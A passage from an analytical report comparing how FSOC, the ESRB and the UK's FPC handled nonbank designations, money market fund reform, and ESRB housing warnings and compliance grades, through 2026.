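FSOC has a committee to help it consider, make and review designations. The committee's charter requires it to meet every quarter. It did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to the *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, which brings together the inspectors general of most of FSOC's member agencies. The committee therefore missed about 18 meetings.

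FSOC said the committee had not met because the council had not identified any company for designation. Two other committees, one of deputies and one on systemic risk, met regularly and looked for threats. The inspectors general accepted this explanation and found no problem with how FSOC carried out its duties under section 113. They suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. They did not judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate, because the council was already planning to replace it.

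The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A committee with no cases has little to discuss, but regular meetings would also have required officials to consider every few months whether any company should be reviewed for designation. Under the suggested change, the committee's schedule would not require this. The gap also covers parts of two administrations with opposite views on designation, so the guidance in force can hardly be the whole reason.

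The Congressional Research Service offers three possible explanations for the lack of designations since 2018. There may be no dangerous nonbank companies left, although the largest have generally grown. Members may believe that designation does not reduce risk. Or designation may have become politically impossible, a view that the history partly supports. Because FSOC designated only four companies, they could complain of being singled out. Three were insurers, so the industry could argue that the federal government was taking over regulation that Congress had left to the states. No securities firm was designated, although investment banks had been central to the crisis. The process was also slow, with more than a year between the final rule and the first designation.

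Section 117 of the Act applies to large banking groups that received government capital in the crisis. If such a group gives up its status as a bank holding company, it is treated as a designated company and stays under stricter regulation unless FSOC agrees that it poses no systemic risk. Zions Bank, which made this change, won its appeal to the council in 2018. No other company has used the procedure.

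### Eight market utilities that never left

FSOC had much less trouble with the payment, clearing and settlement systems that it designated in 2012, which the law calls financial market utilities. The eight are:

- Clearing House Payments Company, which runs a large payment system, and CLS Bank, which settles foreign exchange trades. The Federal Reserve is the main regulator of both.
- Chicago Mercantile Exchange and ICE Clear Credit, which clear derivatives under the CFTC.
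- Depository Trust Company, National Securities Clearing Corporation, Fixed Income Clearing Corporation and Options Clearing Corporation, which clear or settle trades in shares, bonds and options under the SEC.

The council considers the value of a system's transactions, the exposures it creates, its links with other systems and the effect of its failure. Designating a system or ending its designation requires the same vote as for a company, so voting rules cannot explain why the systems' designations lasted and those of the four companies did not.

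A better explanation is that designation changed little for the utilities, whereas MetLife and the others came under a new supervisor that had not finished writing its standards. The utilities also had less reason to fear losing business. An insurer with extra capital requirements must compete with insurers that don't face them, but most traders cannot easily move to another clearing house.

The law also gives utilities fewer ways to challenge or end a designation. A utility can ask FSOC for a hearing, but it cannot go to court if the council rejects its appeal. FSOC does not have to reconsider these designations every year. The absence of lawsuits is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems, though the utilities do not appear to have campaigned against designation as the insurers did.

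### Regulating firms or activities

The changes in guidance reflect a disagreement about whether to regulate particular companies or the activities that many companies share. Supporters of the activity approach argue that it treats competitors equally. If 20 insurers all invest borrowed cash in bonds that are hard to sell, and FSOC designates only the three largest, the other 17 can continue the practice and may take business from them. A rule about the practice would cover all 20. Supporters also argue that this approach leaves regulation to agencies that know the business, and that it can address a risk that comes from many small firms, none of which would qualify for designation.

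The argument for regulating firms starts from 2008, when the failure or near-failure of particular companies made the crisis worse. A company can combine several activities that are each tolerable alone but all need cash at the same time. A supervisor of the whole group might notice this risk where rules for each activity could miss it. Some activities also fall outside every regulator's powers.

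The two approaches can work together, and in principle a council should use whichever fits the risk. But FSOC can only recommend rules for an activity, and regulators have adopted almost none to address systemic risk since 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Putting activities first therefore requires the council to try nonbinding recommendations before it considers designation, which is binding. The 2026 proposal would at least let FSOC turn to designation when an agency fails to act.

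Congress could also set a size above which stricter rules apply automatically, as it does for banks, so that no vote on each company would be needed. This would leave less room for inaction bias and for reversals after elections. But each industry would probably need its own threshold, because a finance company with $500bn of debt owes that money to lenders, whereas a fund manager with $500bn of clients' money does not.

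## Money market funds: one risk before three councils

A money market fund pools cash from companies, pension funds, local authorities and households, and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and large businesses. Investors use it much like a bank account, but it has no deposit insurance and usually no capital to absorb losses. FSOC, the ESRB and the FPC have all dealt with the risk that investors will withdraw from these funds in a panic, so their results here are easier to compare than their work on mortgages or insurers.

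### Why investors run

An ordinary investment fund buys back its shares at their market value, but many money market funds promise a fixed price of 1.00. FSOC's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012) explains that US law then let these funds value their holdings at cost, adjusted gradually towards the amount due at maturity, and round the share price to the nearest cent. The price could therefore stay at $1.00 while the assets were worth up to 0.5% more or less. If the gap grew larger, the fund's board had to consider repricing the shares, which is known as "breaking the buck".

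Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and assets worth $99.5m, or $0.995 per share. Investors who leave still receive $1.00 per share. If investors holding half the shares leave, the fund pays out $50m and has $49.5m left for the other 50 million shares, or $0.99 each. The investors who left have passed their part of the loss to those who stayed.

| Share of investors who leave at 1.00 | Value left per remaining share |
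|---|---|
| None | 0.995 |
| 20% | 0.994 |
| 50% | 0.990 |
| 80% | 0.975 |

Leaving early is therefore sensible even for an investor who thinks the original loss is trivial. The table is also based on the fund selling its assets at their current price. In a panic it may have to accept less, which increases the loss for everyone still in the fund. Letting the share price float with the value of the assets removes the gain from rounding but not the added loss from selling at lower prices.

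The Reserve Primary Fund, which had $62bn in assets, "broke the buck" in September 2008 after Lehman Brothers failed, meaning its shares fell below $1. Its investors eventually got back about 99 cents on the dollar. But within days, investors withdrew more than $300bn from "prime" funds, which lend to banks and businesses, and even companies with the best credit ratings could not borrow in the commercial paper market. The Treasury guaranteed more than $3 trillion of money fund shares and the Federal Reserve provided emergency lending to help stop the run.

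### A missing majority at the SEC

The SEC, which regulates American money market funds, tightened its rules in 2010. It required funds to hold at least 10% of their assets in daily liquid assets, which would become cash within a day, and 30% in weekly liquid assets, which would generally become cash within a week or were short-term government securities. The rules made it easier for funds to survive a run, but kept the fixed price that gave investors a reason to start one.

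SEC chair Mary Schapiro wanted to go further. Her staff drafted a proposal for either a floating price or a small capital buffer combined with a delay on part of each withdrawal. On 22 August 2012 she announced that three of the five commissioners would not support even publishing it for comment. *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* (Schapiro, 2012) noted that fund managers had notified the SEC of support for their funds, or asked it for relief, more than 300 times since the 1980s. The fixed price had looked safe partly because of this repeated support. She urged other policymakers to act in the SEC's place.

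The three commissioners had different objections. Luis Aguilar worried about tightening rules for one part of the cash management industry when other pools of cash were largely unregulated (*Commissioner Aguilar Responds to Chairman's Statement on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), on Jim Hamilton's blog). He preferred a concept release, an earlier and more general kind of consultation. Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher argued that the evidence did not support the changes and said they were "dismayed" by Schapiro's account of events (*Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform* (2012), on the same blog).

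Schapiro also had allies and a vote on FSOC, where the three commissioners had no vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that FSOC reportedly started its section 120 procedure at her request because she could not get a majority at her own agency.

### How FSOC used section 120

FSOC can recommend stricter standards for an activity under section 120 only if it finds that the activity could spread serious problems between financial companies or through markets. It must also consider the cost to long-term growth. The agency has 90 days to comply or explain, starting when FSOC issues its final recommendation after the public consultation.

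Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner wrote to the council's members in September 2012, urging them to act. On 13 November they voted unanimously to publish three options:

- **A floating price.** Shares would trade at the market value of the fund's assets, as in other mutual funds.
- **A small buffer and a delay.** Funds would hold up to 1% in extra assets to absorb losses. Each large investor would also have to wait 30 days for 3% of its highest recent balance above $100,000. A company with $1.1m in the fund could withdraw most of it at once but would wait for $30,000. If the fund's losses exceeded its buffer, the delayed money of investors who had recently withdrawn would take the first losses.
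- **A larger buffer.** Funds would hold 3% against losses, or possibly less if they also met stricter rules on diversification.

The second option dealt most directly with the incentive in the example above, because an investor could no longer escape the whole loss by withdrawing first. It would have exempted funds holding only US government debt.

FSOC said it expected not to issue a final recommendation if the SEC adopted meaningful structural reforms itself. If the SEC refused, FSOC said it could designate individual funds or their managers for Federal Reserve supervision, or use its powers over payment and settlement activities to impose risk standards across the industry.

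Large fund managers objected strongly. Lawyers for Federated Investors, one of the biggest, told regulators that FSOC was using section 120 arbitrarily (Federated Investors, 2013). The council extended the comment period to 15 February 2013 at the request of the SEC's chair. The extension also gave the public time to consider a new SEC staff study (U.S. Treasury Department, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Extends Comment Period for Proposed Recommendations*, 2013).

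The SEC proposed new rules in June 2013 and adopted them on 23 July 2014. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting July 31, 2014* (2014) records that FSOC discussed the rules eight days later and decided not to proceed "at this time" to a final recommendation. FSOC has not issued one since, so Section 120 has never required an agency to comply or explain, even in the one case where FSOC used the procedure.

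### Did FSOC change the SEC's mind?

The timing suggests FSOC's intervention helped. The SEC had no majority for consulting in August 2012, FSOC intervened in November, and the SEC voted unanimously for a proposal the following June. Aguilar, Paredes and Gallagher were still commissioners, so new appointments cannot explain that vote. Aguilar and Gallagher also voted for the final rule, which passed three to two.

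Schwarcz and Zaring, in *Regulation by Threat*, argue that agencies act when they fear losing part of their territory to the Federal Reserve, and give the SEC's money market rules as an example. Designation would have brought the Federal Reserve into an industry that the SEC had overseen for decades. (The two law professors had supported FSOC in testimony and in the MetLife litigation, so they were not neutral observers.)

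But the commissioners also got some of what they had asked for. The SEC staff study of November 2012 answered questions that the three of them had posed, and the 2013 proposal dropped the capital buffer and the delay on withdrawals that were in the version they had rejected. The SEC proposed two alternatives: a floating price for prime funds sold to institutions, or withdrawal fees and temporary bans on withdrawals (known as gates) when a fund ran short of liquid assets. The final rule combined the two, while government funds and funds for individuals kept the fixed price.

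FSOC's pressure probably explains why the SEC returned to the subject so quickly, but it explains much less of what the SEC decided. The council had warned in 2012 that fees and gates might encourage runs across the industry in a crisis. According to its minutes, members discussed monitoring this problem in July 2014. They could have issued a final recommendation for something stronger, but they accepted the compromise.

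### The test in March 2020

Under the 2014 rules, which took full effect in October 2016, a fund's board could charge a fee or suspend withdrawals if weekly liquid assets fell below 30%. An investor who saw the figure drop from 40% to 32% had good reason to withdraw before it fell below 30%. A fund might also avoid using its liquid assets to pay investors, because that would bring it closer to the threshold.

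During the market panic at the start of the pandemic, publicly offered prime funds for institutions lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks, and the Federal Reserve again set up an emergency lending programme. Lei Li and colleagues (Review of Financial Studies, 2021) found that investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the threshold for imposing gates. The funds had suffered a run in 2008 without gates and might have done so again, but this is fairly strong evidence that the gates made the 2020 run worse.

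The SEC proposed another reform in December 2021 and adopted it in July 2023. The reform abolished the gates, removed the link between fees and the 30% threshold, and raised the minimums to 25% for daily and 50% for weekly liquid assets. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must now generally charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, so that departing investors pay the cost of selling assets. The last parts took effect in October 2024.

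FSOC supported further reform but did not use section 120 again. The reform needed only a majority at the SEC, although that vote was also three to two, because the agency could write the rule under its existing powers without asking Congress.

### The European Union: from recommendation to regulation

The ESRB made its first recommendation on money market funds in December 2012, a month after FSOC published its options. It asked the European Commission to require all fixed-price funds to switch to a variable price. It also called for stronger liquidity rules and better disclosure.

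The Commission proposed a regulation in September 2013, but did not follow the main recommendation. Under its proposal, funds could have kept the fixed price if they built up a 3% capital buffer, the same size as in FSOC's third option. The European Parliament and the member states then took almost four years to agree on a law. Countries had different interests because Ireland and Luxembourg were home to most of the fixed-price funds, while French funds generally had variable prices.

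Regulation 2017/1131, which fully applied from January 2019, includes the binding liquidity rules the ESRB sought, but it drops the capital buffer and keeps the fixed price in a modified form. Funds invested mainly in public debt can keep a constant price. A new category, the low-volatility fund, can also use a stable price as long as its assets stay within 0.2% of that value. All stable-price funds must keep at least 10% in daily and 30% in weekly liquid assets, while variable-price funds need only 7.5% and 15%.

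In March 2020, low-volatility funds in US dollars lost about 27% of their assets. The ESRB responded in December 2021 with a second recommendation to the Commission, asking for legislation by the end of 2023. The legislation would move low-volatility funds to a variable price, remove the link between liquidity thresholds and restrictions on withdrawals, and raise liquidity requirements.

The Commission has not proposed it, and found in a 2023 review that the existing regulation had worked broadly well. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (May 2026) sets benchmarks for weekly liquid assets of 40% for stable-price funds and 20% for others. Managers and supervisors should look more closely at a fund that stays below its benchmark, but the fund does not break the law unless it falls below the existing minimum.

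The 40% figure comes from a scenario in which a stable-price fund pays out 30% of its assets in a week and can sell only its liquid assets. A simplified calculation gives a similar result. A fund that starts with 100 and pays out 30 has 70 left. It needs another 7 to keep 10% of that in daily liquid assets, so it must start with about 37 in liquid assets.

The Commission thought a binding minimum at the new levels would be disproportionate, because funds have different investors and many will never face withdrawals on that scale. It also found that funds had rebuilt their liquidity under pressure. One low-volatility fund lost 45% of its assets in 2020 without its weekly liquid assets falling below 30%.

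This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as the Commission acknowledges in a footnote, central banks were supporting the commercial paper market at the time, so it is hard to know how the funds would have done without that support. The benchmark will also change little for most funds. Low-volatility funds held an average of 50% in weekly liquid assets between 2020 and 2025, and three-quarters averaged more than 43%. A binding rule would have mattered mainly for the funds with the least liquidity and for any fund that might later have reduced its holdings.

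The guidance came more than six years after the panic, although the European Commission's *New measures to enhance the EU's money market funds framework* (2026) presents it as decisive and timely. Under "act or explain", the Commission gave an explanation and took some milder action instead of proposing the legislation that the ESRB had requested.

### Sterling funds beyond British control

The UK was still in the EU when the 2017 regulation took effect, and kept it in domestic law after leaving. It can now write its own rules, but most of the sterling money fund industry is in Ireland and Luxembourg. Sterling funds based in the EU hold nearly €450bn, which is about 23% of the EU industry's €1.95 trillion and far more than UK-based funds hold.

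In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply. Pension funds using borrowed money in liability-driven investment strategies had to provide cash to their lenders and trading partners at short notice, and many took it out of money market funds. According to the European Commission, the median low-volatility sterling fund lost 9% of its assets in a week, while the worst-hit 1% of funds lost almost 37%. Although the problem began in Britain, Irish and Luxembourg supervisors were responsible for most of the funds.

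The FPC has supported international efforts to make the funds safer, but it cannot issue a direction on their liquidity. It could make a recommendation to the FCA, but that would not give the FCA authority over how much liquidity an Irish fund holds.

In December 2023 the FCA consulted on minimums of 15% for daily and 50% for weekly liquid assets in UK-based funds. It also proposed removing the link between liquidity levels and restrictions on withdrawals. Almost all respondents supported removing the link, but a large majority questioned the higher minimums.

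By June 2026 the FCA had settled on a softer plan. A new rule would require each fund to hold enough liquidity to be resilient. Under the accompanying guidance, this would normally mean 40% in weekly liquid assets for stable-price funds and 20% for others, though funds could temporarily fall below those levels to pay investors. The strict minimums of 30% and 15% would stay, as would the existing minimums for daily liquid assets.

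The FCA based the change on new data and a Bank of England exercise on how the financial system would respond to a market shock. In some scenarios, investors withdrew less from money funds than they had in earlier crises, partly because firms had found other ways to raise cash. That is a legitimate reason to lower the figure, but the industry's location probably affected the decision too. The new levels match the Commission's benchmarks exactly, and a strict 50% minimum would have put UK-based funds at a disadvantage without protecting investors in most sterling funds.

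The benchmark would also leave little margin if the worst withdrawals of 2022 were repeated. A fund with 40% in weekly liquid assets could pay out 37% of its total assets in a week, but weekly liquid assets would then make up just under 5% of what remained. If withdrawals continued, the fund would have to sell other assets.

Britain has some influence over foreign funds because they need permission to sell to British investors, and it could make that permission depend on higher liquidity. But British companies, insurers, pension funds and local authorities use these funds to manage their cash, so shutting the funds out would cause problems at home. Rigby (2026), the Treasury minister responsible, instead welcomed the Commission's report and said the government would extend the temporary arrangement that lets EU funds keep selling in the UK. She expected the new domestic regime by the end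 of 2026. As far as the published record shows, the FCA had not issued final rules by late November.

### What explains the different results

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's first call for reform | July 2011, FSOC annual report | December 2012, ESRB recommendation | Covered by EU process |
| First binding reform afterwards | July 2014 | June 2017 | June 2017, as an EU member |
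| Fully in force | October 2016 | January 2019 | January 2019 |
| Binding reform after March 2020 | July 2023 | None by late 2026 | Planned for end of 2026 |
| Weekly liquid assets, stable-price funds | 50% minimum | 30% minimum, 40% benchmark | 30% minimum, 40% in planned guidance |

The definitions of weekly liquid assets differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The dates also make FSOC look slightly better than it should, because the SEC had been working on structural reform before the council first called for it.

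The United States took three years to get from its council's first call for reform to a binding rule, and the EU took four and a half. After 2020, the SEC finished a second reform in a little over three years, while the EU still had no new binding requirement after more than six. FSOC's powers do not explain the difference in speed, because its recommendations are no more binding than the ESRB's and it never issued a final one to the SEC.

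The most important difference is who can write the rule. Three SEC commissioners can adopt one after a public consultation. When the ESRB recommends a change to EU law, the Commission must propose it before the Parliament and a qualified majority of member states can agree to it. FSOC could make progress by persuading one or two commissioners, but the ESRB had nobody with comparable influence to persuade.

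The SEC's willingness mattered as well, because it had the same rule-making powers in August 2012, when it refused to consult on reform, as in June 2013, when it agreed to. FSOC was most useful while the SEC was unwilling to act. It gave Schapiro another way to pursue reform and put pressure on the SEC, which did not want the Federal Reserve regulating its funds.

In the UK, the FPC's stronger powers helped little because they did not cover the funds and most of the industry was abroad. Even a direction to the FCA would have applied mainly to the small domestic sector. For funds based abroad, Britain had to negotiate with the Commission or threaten to restrict its own investors' access to them.

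## ESRB warnings and recommendations on housing, 2016 to 2026

The ESRB cannot set rules for banks, so its work on housing depends on persuading governments to act. Between 2016 and 2021 it warned 18 countries about their mortgage markets and sent recommendations to eight of them. Most of the 18 responded by making banks hold more capital or by limiting how much households could borrow, though some have since loosened or withdrawn their measures.

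### From risk assessment to grade

Every quarter, ESRB staff look for material changes since the previous risk assessment, and officials from the member authorities then discuss them. The board also carried out three larger reviews of housing. The first covered the EU, and the later two covered the European Economic Area, which also includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In each review, the board assessed how vulnerable each country's housing market was and whether national policy did enough to address that vulnerability.

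If policy falls short, the ESRB can send the government a warning, which describes the danger but does not require action. The first warnings, in 2016, concerned rising household debt and house prices. According to Fox News' *EU financial watchdog warns 8 countries on mortgage debt*, the board saw no short-term trouble in any of the eight countries it warned. That is a good time to take precautions, although ministers are hard to persuade when trouble is not imminent.

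If the country's response is inadequate, the ESRB can follow up with a recommendation that lists specific measures and deadlines. Some measures raise banks' capital, and others limit loans relative to the home's value or the borrower's income. EU law provides the capital tools, but borrower limits depend entirely on national law, so the ESRB may have to ask a country to create the power to set them. Such limits are also "deeply unpopular", according to FM Magazine's *ECB confronts housing bubble with limited tools*.

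The country must then report what it has done or justify doing nothing. De Nederlandsche Bank (2021), the Dutch central bank, did this by filling in an ESRB template. A team of experts from the ESRB's member authorities grades the reply and discusses its findings with the country, which can supply more information before the grade becomes final. The General Board approves the results, and the ESRB publishes them.

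The board also chooses whether to publish the original warning or recommendation. It published all of those on housing, two to three months after adopting them. The delay gives a government time to announce measures before the criticism becomes public. Dierick, in an article for the Belgian Financial Forum, attributes the high compliance rate partly to the possibility of publication, along with the ESRB's membership and the duty to act or explain.

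| Adopted | Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, UK | None |
| June 2019 | September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
| December 2021 | February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

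Six of the eight countries the ESRB warned in 2016 received a recommendation less than three years later. Austria did not receive one for more than five years. It was not among the 11 countries whose policies the ESRB found inadequate in 2019, but by 2021 the ESRB had concluded that Austria was not doing enough.

### What the 18 countries did

All 18 countries tightened their policies after their warnings, according to the ESRB's 2024 review. Most introduced or raised capital buffers or set limits for borrowers. The ESRB later judged the measures sufficient and appropriate in eight countries and inadequate in ten. All of those ten except Bulgaria and Croatia received the recommendations in the table.

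Housing risks could remain high even where the ESRB judged policy sufficient. Norway received no recommendation, but the ESRB's 2022 assessment, reproduced by the blog Unassuming Economist (2022), still rated its housing vulnerabilities as high. The judgement could also go out of date. Hungary was among the eight countries with sufficient measures, yet it later introduced a 1% capital buffer on property loans. The Hungarian authority said that homes had been significantly overvalued since 2020 and that rapid credit growth and state-subsidised lending had made this worse.

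The ESRB planned to reassess Bulgaria and Croatia in early 2025. Its annual report for 2024 describes a reassessment in which some unnamed countries had fast-moving housing markets but had recently adopted policies that should contain the risks. The description fits Bulgaria, which introduced limits on mortgages relative to home values and borrowers' incomes in October 2024, and Croatia, which did so in July 2025.

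Neither Croatia nor Bulgaria appears to have received a recommendation. In July 2025, an ESRB official told the European Parliament that the board had issued eight recommendations on housing, the same number as before the reassessment. Both countries have since announced that they will raise the countercyclical capital buffer, Croatia to 2% from January 2027 and Bulgaria to 2.25% from the second quarter.

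These policies had not cooled the Croatian market by the summer of 2026. Croatia Week's *Croatian Central Bank warns of rising interest rate and property market risks* (2026) reports that the central bank was still concerned about rapid lending and sharply rising house prices. The policies may still have made banks and new borrowers safer, which is a large part of their purpose.

### Germany: more capital but no borrower limits

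The ESRB warned Germany in June 2019 and sent it a recommendation in December 2021. The board asked Germany to do the following:

- limit mortgages relative to the value of the home;
- make banks hold more capital against housing risks;
- monitor the market closely, and limit mortgages relative to income if the results showed a need;
- add income limits to the tools available under German law.

Germany acted quickly to raise bank capital requirements. In January 2022 BaFin, the country's financial supervisor, announced a countercyclical buffer of 0.75%, which banks had to meet from February 2023, and a separate buffer of 2% on loans secured by homes. BaFin sized the housing buffer to cover potential losses in a scenario such as a 30% fall in house prices combined with a large rise in unemployment. The two buffers preserved about €23.9bn of capital in the banking system, according to the ESRB's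 *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024).

The housing buffer is modest for a single bank. A bank with €50bn of German mortgages at a 20% risk weight has €10bn of risk-weighted assets from them, so a 2% buffer is €200m, or 0.4% of the loans.

Germany did not limit mortgages relative to home values. Instead, BaFin and the German Financial Stability Committee publicly urged lenders to be careful. They argued that lending was already becoming safer, citing a credit broker's data in which the average loan fell from 83% of the home's value in 2019 to 73% in late 2022. Higher interest rates had also sharply reduced new lending since mid-2022.

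The assessors accepted this explanation, although they recognised that one broker's customers might not represent the whole market. They also thought that public appeals were unlikely to work as well as limits. In their view, a limit would have been prudent and unlikely to do much harm, because most loans were already well below any level Germany might set. Germany treated that as a reason not to have a limit, although the UK introduced its loan-to-income limit in similar circumstances, before it constrained most lenders.

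A German survey in mid-2022 found that new borrowers' debt payments had risen relative to their incomes, even though their total debt had fallen relative to income. The German authorities said they could not justify even a non-binding limit because lenders had used inconsistent definitions. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had launched a regular collection of mortgage data in September 2021, but the first figures arrived only in May 2023 and had quality problems.

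Caution about poor data is reasonable, since a badly chosen limit could exclude borrowers who can afford their loans. But Germany had received its warning four years before those figures became available. A country that is slow to collect data can cite the lack of data as a reason for not acting, and the ESRB's procedure does little to prevent this.

The buffers also came late, with banks not required to meet the new countercyclical buffer until more than three and a half years after the warning. The pandemic explains some of the delay, because authorities were releasing capital in 2020 rather than adding to it. By February 2023 the lending boom was over, so the buffers could protect banks from losses on existing mortgages but could do little to restrain the boom itself.

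### How Germany earned "fully compliant"

The ESRB's grades are "fully compliant" (1 point), "largely compliant" (0.75), "partially compliant" (0.5), "materially non-compliant" (0.25) and "non-compliant" (0). A country that takes no action but gives a sufficient explanation receives 1 point, the same as for full compliance. If its explanation is insufficient, it receives 0.

For each measure, the content of the response counts for three-quarters of the score. Proportionality (whether the response suits the size of the risk) and reporting on time each count for one-eighth. For the limit on home values, Germany scored 1 for its explanation, 0.75 for proportionality and 1 for reporting. Its total is 0.75 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 1, or about 0.97.

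| Recommended measure | Germany's response | Grade | Score from published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit loans relative to home values | Public appeals to lenders | Inaction sufficiently explained | 0.97 |
| Raise bank capital | Two buffers | Fully compliant | 1.00 |
| Monitor the market | Surveys and new data collection | Largely compliant | 0.78 |
| Limit loans relative to income, if needed | Public appeals to lenders | Inaction sufficiently explained | 1.00 |

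The last two measures formed a single recommendation, so the ESRB gave each of them half the usual weight. Germany's overall score comes to about 0.95, and anything from 0.90 upwards counts as "fully compliant". (The combined score for those two measures is 0.89, just below that threshold, but the ESRB graded them "fully compliant" together, perhaps after rounding. The overall grade would have been the same either way.)

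If explained inaction had scored zero for content, Germany would have scored about 0.58, in the range for "partially compliant". A separate ESRB assessment in 2023 reached a similar view, finding that Germany only partially met the criteria for adequate policy.

Austria also received an overall grade of "fully compliant". It introduced binding limits for borrowers in August 2022 but explained why it would not add capital measures aimed at housing. The assessors graded six measures across the two countries, three of which the authorities had not carried out.

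The scoring is consistent with the law, because a country that gives a good explanation has met its duty to act or explain. But the label is misleading, because someone who reads only the overall grade would assume that Germany had done what the ESRB asked.

### What the compliance figures measure

By late 2024, the ESRB had assessed compliance with 24 of its recommendations, on housing and other subjects. Of the grades it gave, 61% were "fully compliant", 16% "largely compliant" and 3% "partially compliant". The other 20% went to recipients that had not acted but had sufficiently explained why.

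Only one jurisdiction, which the 2024 review does not name, had ever been graded "non-compliant". The grade concerned a 2020 recommendation on margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a derivatives position loses value. In a volatile market, many firms can receive these demands at once and have to sell assets to meet them. The four percentages already add up to 100 without this grade, presumably because it was rounded down to zero. If so, the ESRB had given more than 200 grades.

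Every grade a recipient receives counts as one observation, and a recommendation can have anywhere from one to 90 recipients. Suppose 90 authorities comply with an easy request to share data, while 23 governments each reject a difficult recommendation addressed to them alone. The compliance rate would be 90 out of 113, or about 80%, even though 23 of the 24 recommendations had failed. The real record is certainly better than that, but readers cannot tell from the overall percentage whether compliance was high on the most important recommendations.

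The ESRB also counted an overall grade for some recommendations and separate grades for the parts of others. Germany's response could appear in the figures as one grade of full compliance or as four grades, two of them for inaction. The true share of inaction could be higher than 20%, because some countries were graded "fully compliant" overall without taking every measure.

The assessors come from the same authorities that the ESRB assesses. The team that assessed Germany and Austria had a chair from Portugal's central bank and members from the Dutch central bank and two Luxembourg authorities. The Netherlands and Luxembourg had both received housing recommendations, and one of the assessors in 2024 had been the contact person for the Dutch central bank's 2021 reply.

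One advantage of this arrangement is that people who run mortgage policy can judge which explanations are plausible. At least two assessors review each country, and none may grade their own authority. Still, assessors have some reason to be lenient if officials from the country they are grading may later grade theirs. There is no evidence that this affected the German or Austrian grades, but an outside reviewer would make the results more convincing.

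### Would countries have acted anyway?

The ESRB's 2024 review credits the warnings with triggering the tightening in all 18 countries. The tightening followed the warnings, but this is weak evidence that the warnings caused it. The ESRB warns countries where housing risks are growing and policy is lagging, and national authorities see the same risks and might tighten without a warning. A better test would compare the warned countries with others that had similar risks but received no warning. There are few good comparisons, however, because the ESRB tries to warn every country where policy falls short.

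Some countries on the list acted for their own reasons before the ESRB warned them. The UK had limited high loan-to-income mortgages two years before its 2016 warning. Germany's Financial Stability Committee recommended a countercyclical buffer of 0.25% in May 2019, a month before the ESRB's warning, but Germany dropped the plan because of the pandemic before banks had to meet the requirement.

The larger German buffers are better evidence of ESRB influence. BaFin announced them about six weeks after the board adopted its recommendation and a month before the ESRB (2022) published it. But authorities elsewhere were also rebuilding buffers after the pandemic, including the FPC in December 2021. The recommendation may have affected the size or timing of the German buffers, but BaFin would probably have raised capital requirements eventually without it.

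BaFin's own views seem to have mattered more than the ESRB's. The ESRB asked for extra capital and for a limit on loans relative to home values. BaFin agreed that banks needed more capital and required it, but saw no need for the limit and did not impose it.

The ESRB also argues that national authorities sometimes welcome a recommendation when they face political obstacles at home. A central bank may want to limit mortgages while the finance ministry fears the reaction from voters. If the ESRB then sends the minister a recommendation, the central bank gains an argument for the limits and the minister can blame the ESRB for them.

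Austria seems to fit this pattern. Its authorities already had guidelines for safe mortgage lending, but banks often made riskier loans than these advised. According to the news report *Austrian central bank sees growing risks from mortgages amid property boom*, which cites data from the first half of 2021, the central bank was insisting that lenders comply. The ESRB recommended binding limits in December 2021, and they took effect in August 2022. The Austrian authorities already wanted safer lending, so the recommendation probably helped mainly to make the limits binding.

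If this explanation is right, the ESRB can strengthen a national authority that already wants to act, but has much less effect on one that does not, for instance because its officials are complacent. That support is still useful, because inaction bias often comes from political pressure on officials who would like to act.

The cases of Bulgaria and Croatia may support the ESRB's claim that countries act early to avoid a recommendation. Both introduced borrower limits around the time the board was due to reassess the two countries, but rapid growth in lending also gave them good domestic reasons to act.

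The effect of the ESRB's general warning of September 2022 is even harder to judge. The board addressed it to the whole EU and its supervisors after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, asking authorities and financial firms to prepare for unlikely but severe events. It did not require anyone to act or explain. The 2024 review claims that the warning helped policymakers push through reforms, but says its effect is hard to quantify. Some of the dangers never materialised, but that does not prove the warning wrong. Firms may have prepared for them, or Europe may have been lucky.

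### What remained by 2026

Several of the measures have since changed, and reducing a buffer as risks fall is normal policy. The ESRB's annual report for 2025 records that Germany halved its housing buffer to 1% in May 2025 because the market had stabilised. Belgium decided to end its 6% buffer on certain banks' mortgages in July 2026 and raise its countercyclical buffer to 1.25%, which would cover the remaining mortgage risk.

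Austria's change was more significant. In July 2025 its legally binding borrower limits became guidance again, with the same figures: loans of up to 90% of the home's value, debt payments of up to 40% of income, and terms of up to 35 years. Austria had earned its "fully compliant" grade for making these limits binding, but the grade only covered the period to June 2023. Lenders had often ignored the guidelines that were in place before the limits became binding.

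House prices across the EU were rising by 5.5% a year at the end of 2025, and the ESRB reported that risks from the housing cycle were building up again. Germany's reply on adding income limits to its law was due in June 2025, but the ESRB's annual report for the year to March 2026 lists no completed or planned assessment of the reply.

In July 2025, Tuomas Peltonen, deputy head of the ESRB's secretariat, asked the European Parliament to include borrower limits in EU law while leaving countries some flexibility. Such a law could close the gap in Germany's legal powers, but national authorities would presumably still decide whether to use the limits.

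## The ESRB's large board and its governance reviews

The national authorities that receive ESRB recommendations also hold most of the votes on the board that adopts them. Of the General Board's 37 votes, 27 belong to national members, one for each EU country and usually the central bank governor. The ECB's president and vice-president have one vote each, as do the three EU supervisory authorities and the European Commission. The leaders of the ESRB's two advisory committees hold the other four. None of the ESRB's reviews has led to a smaller board.

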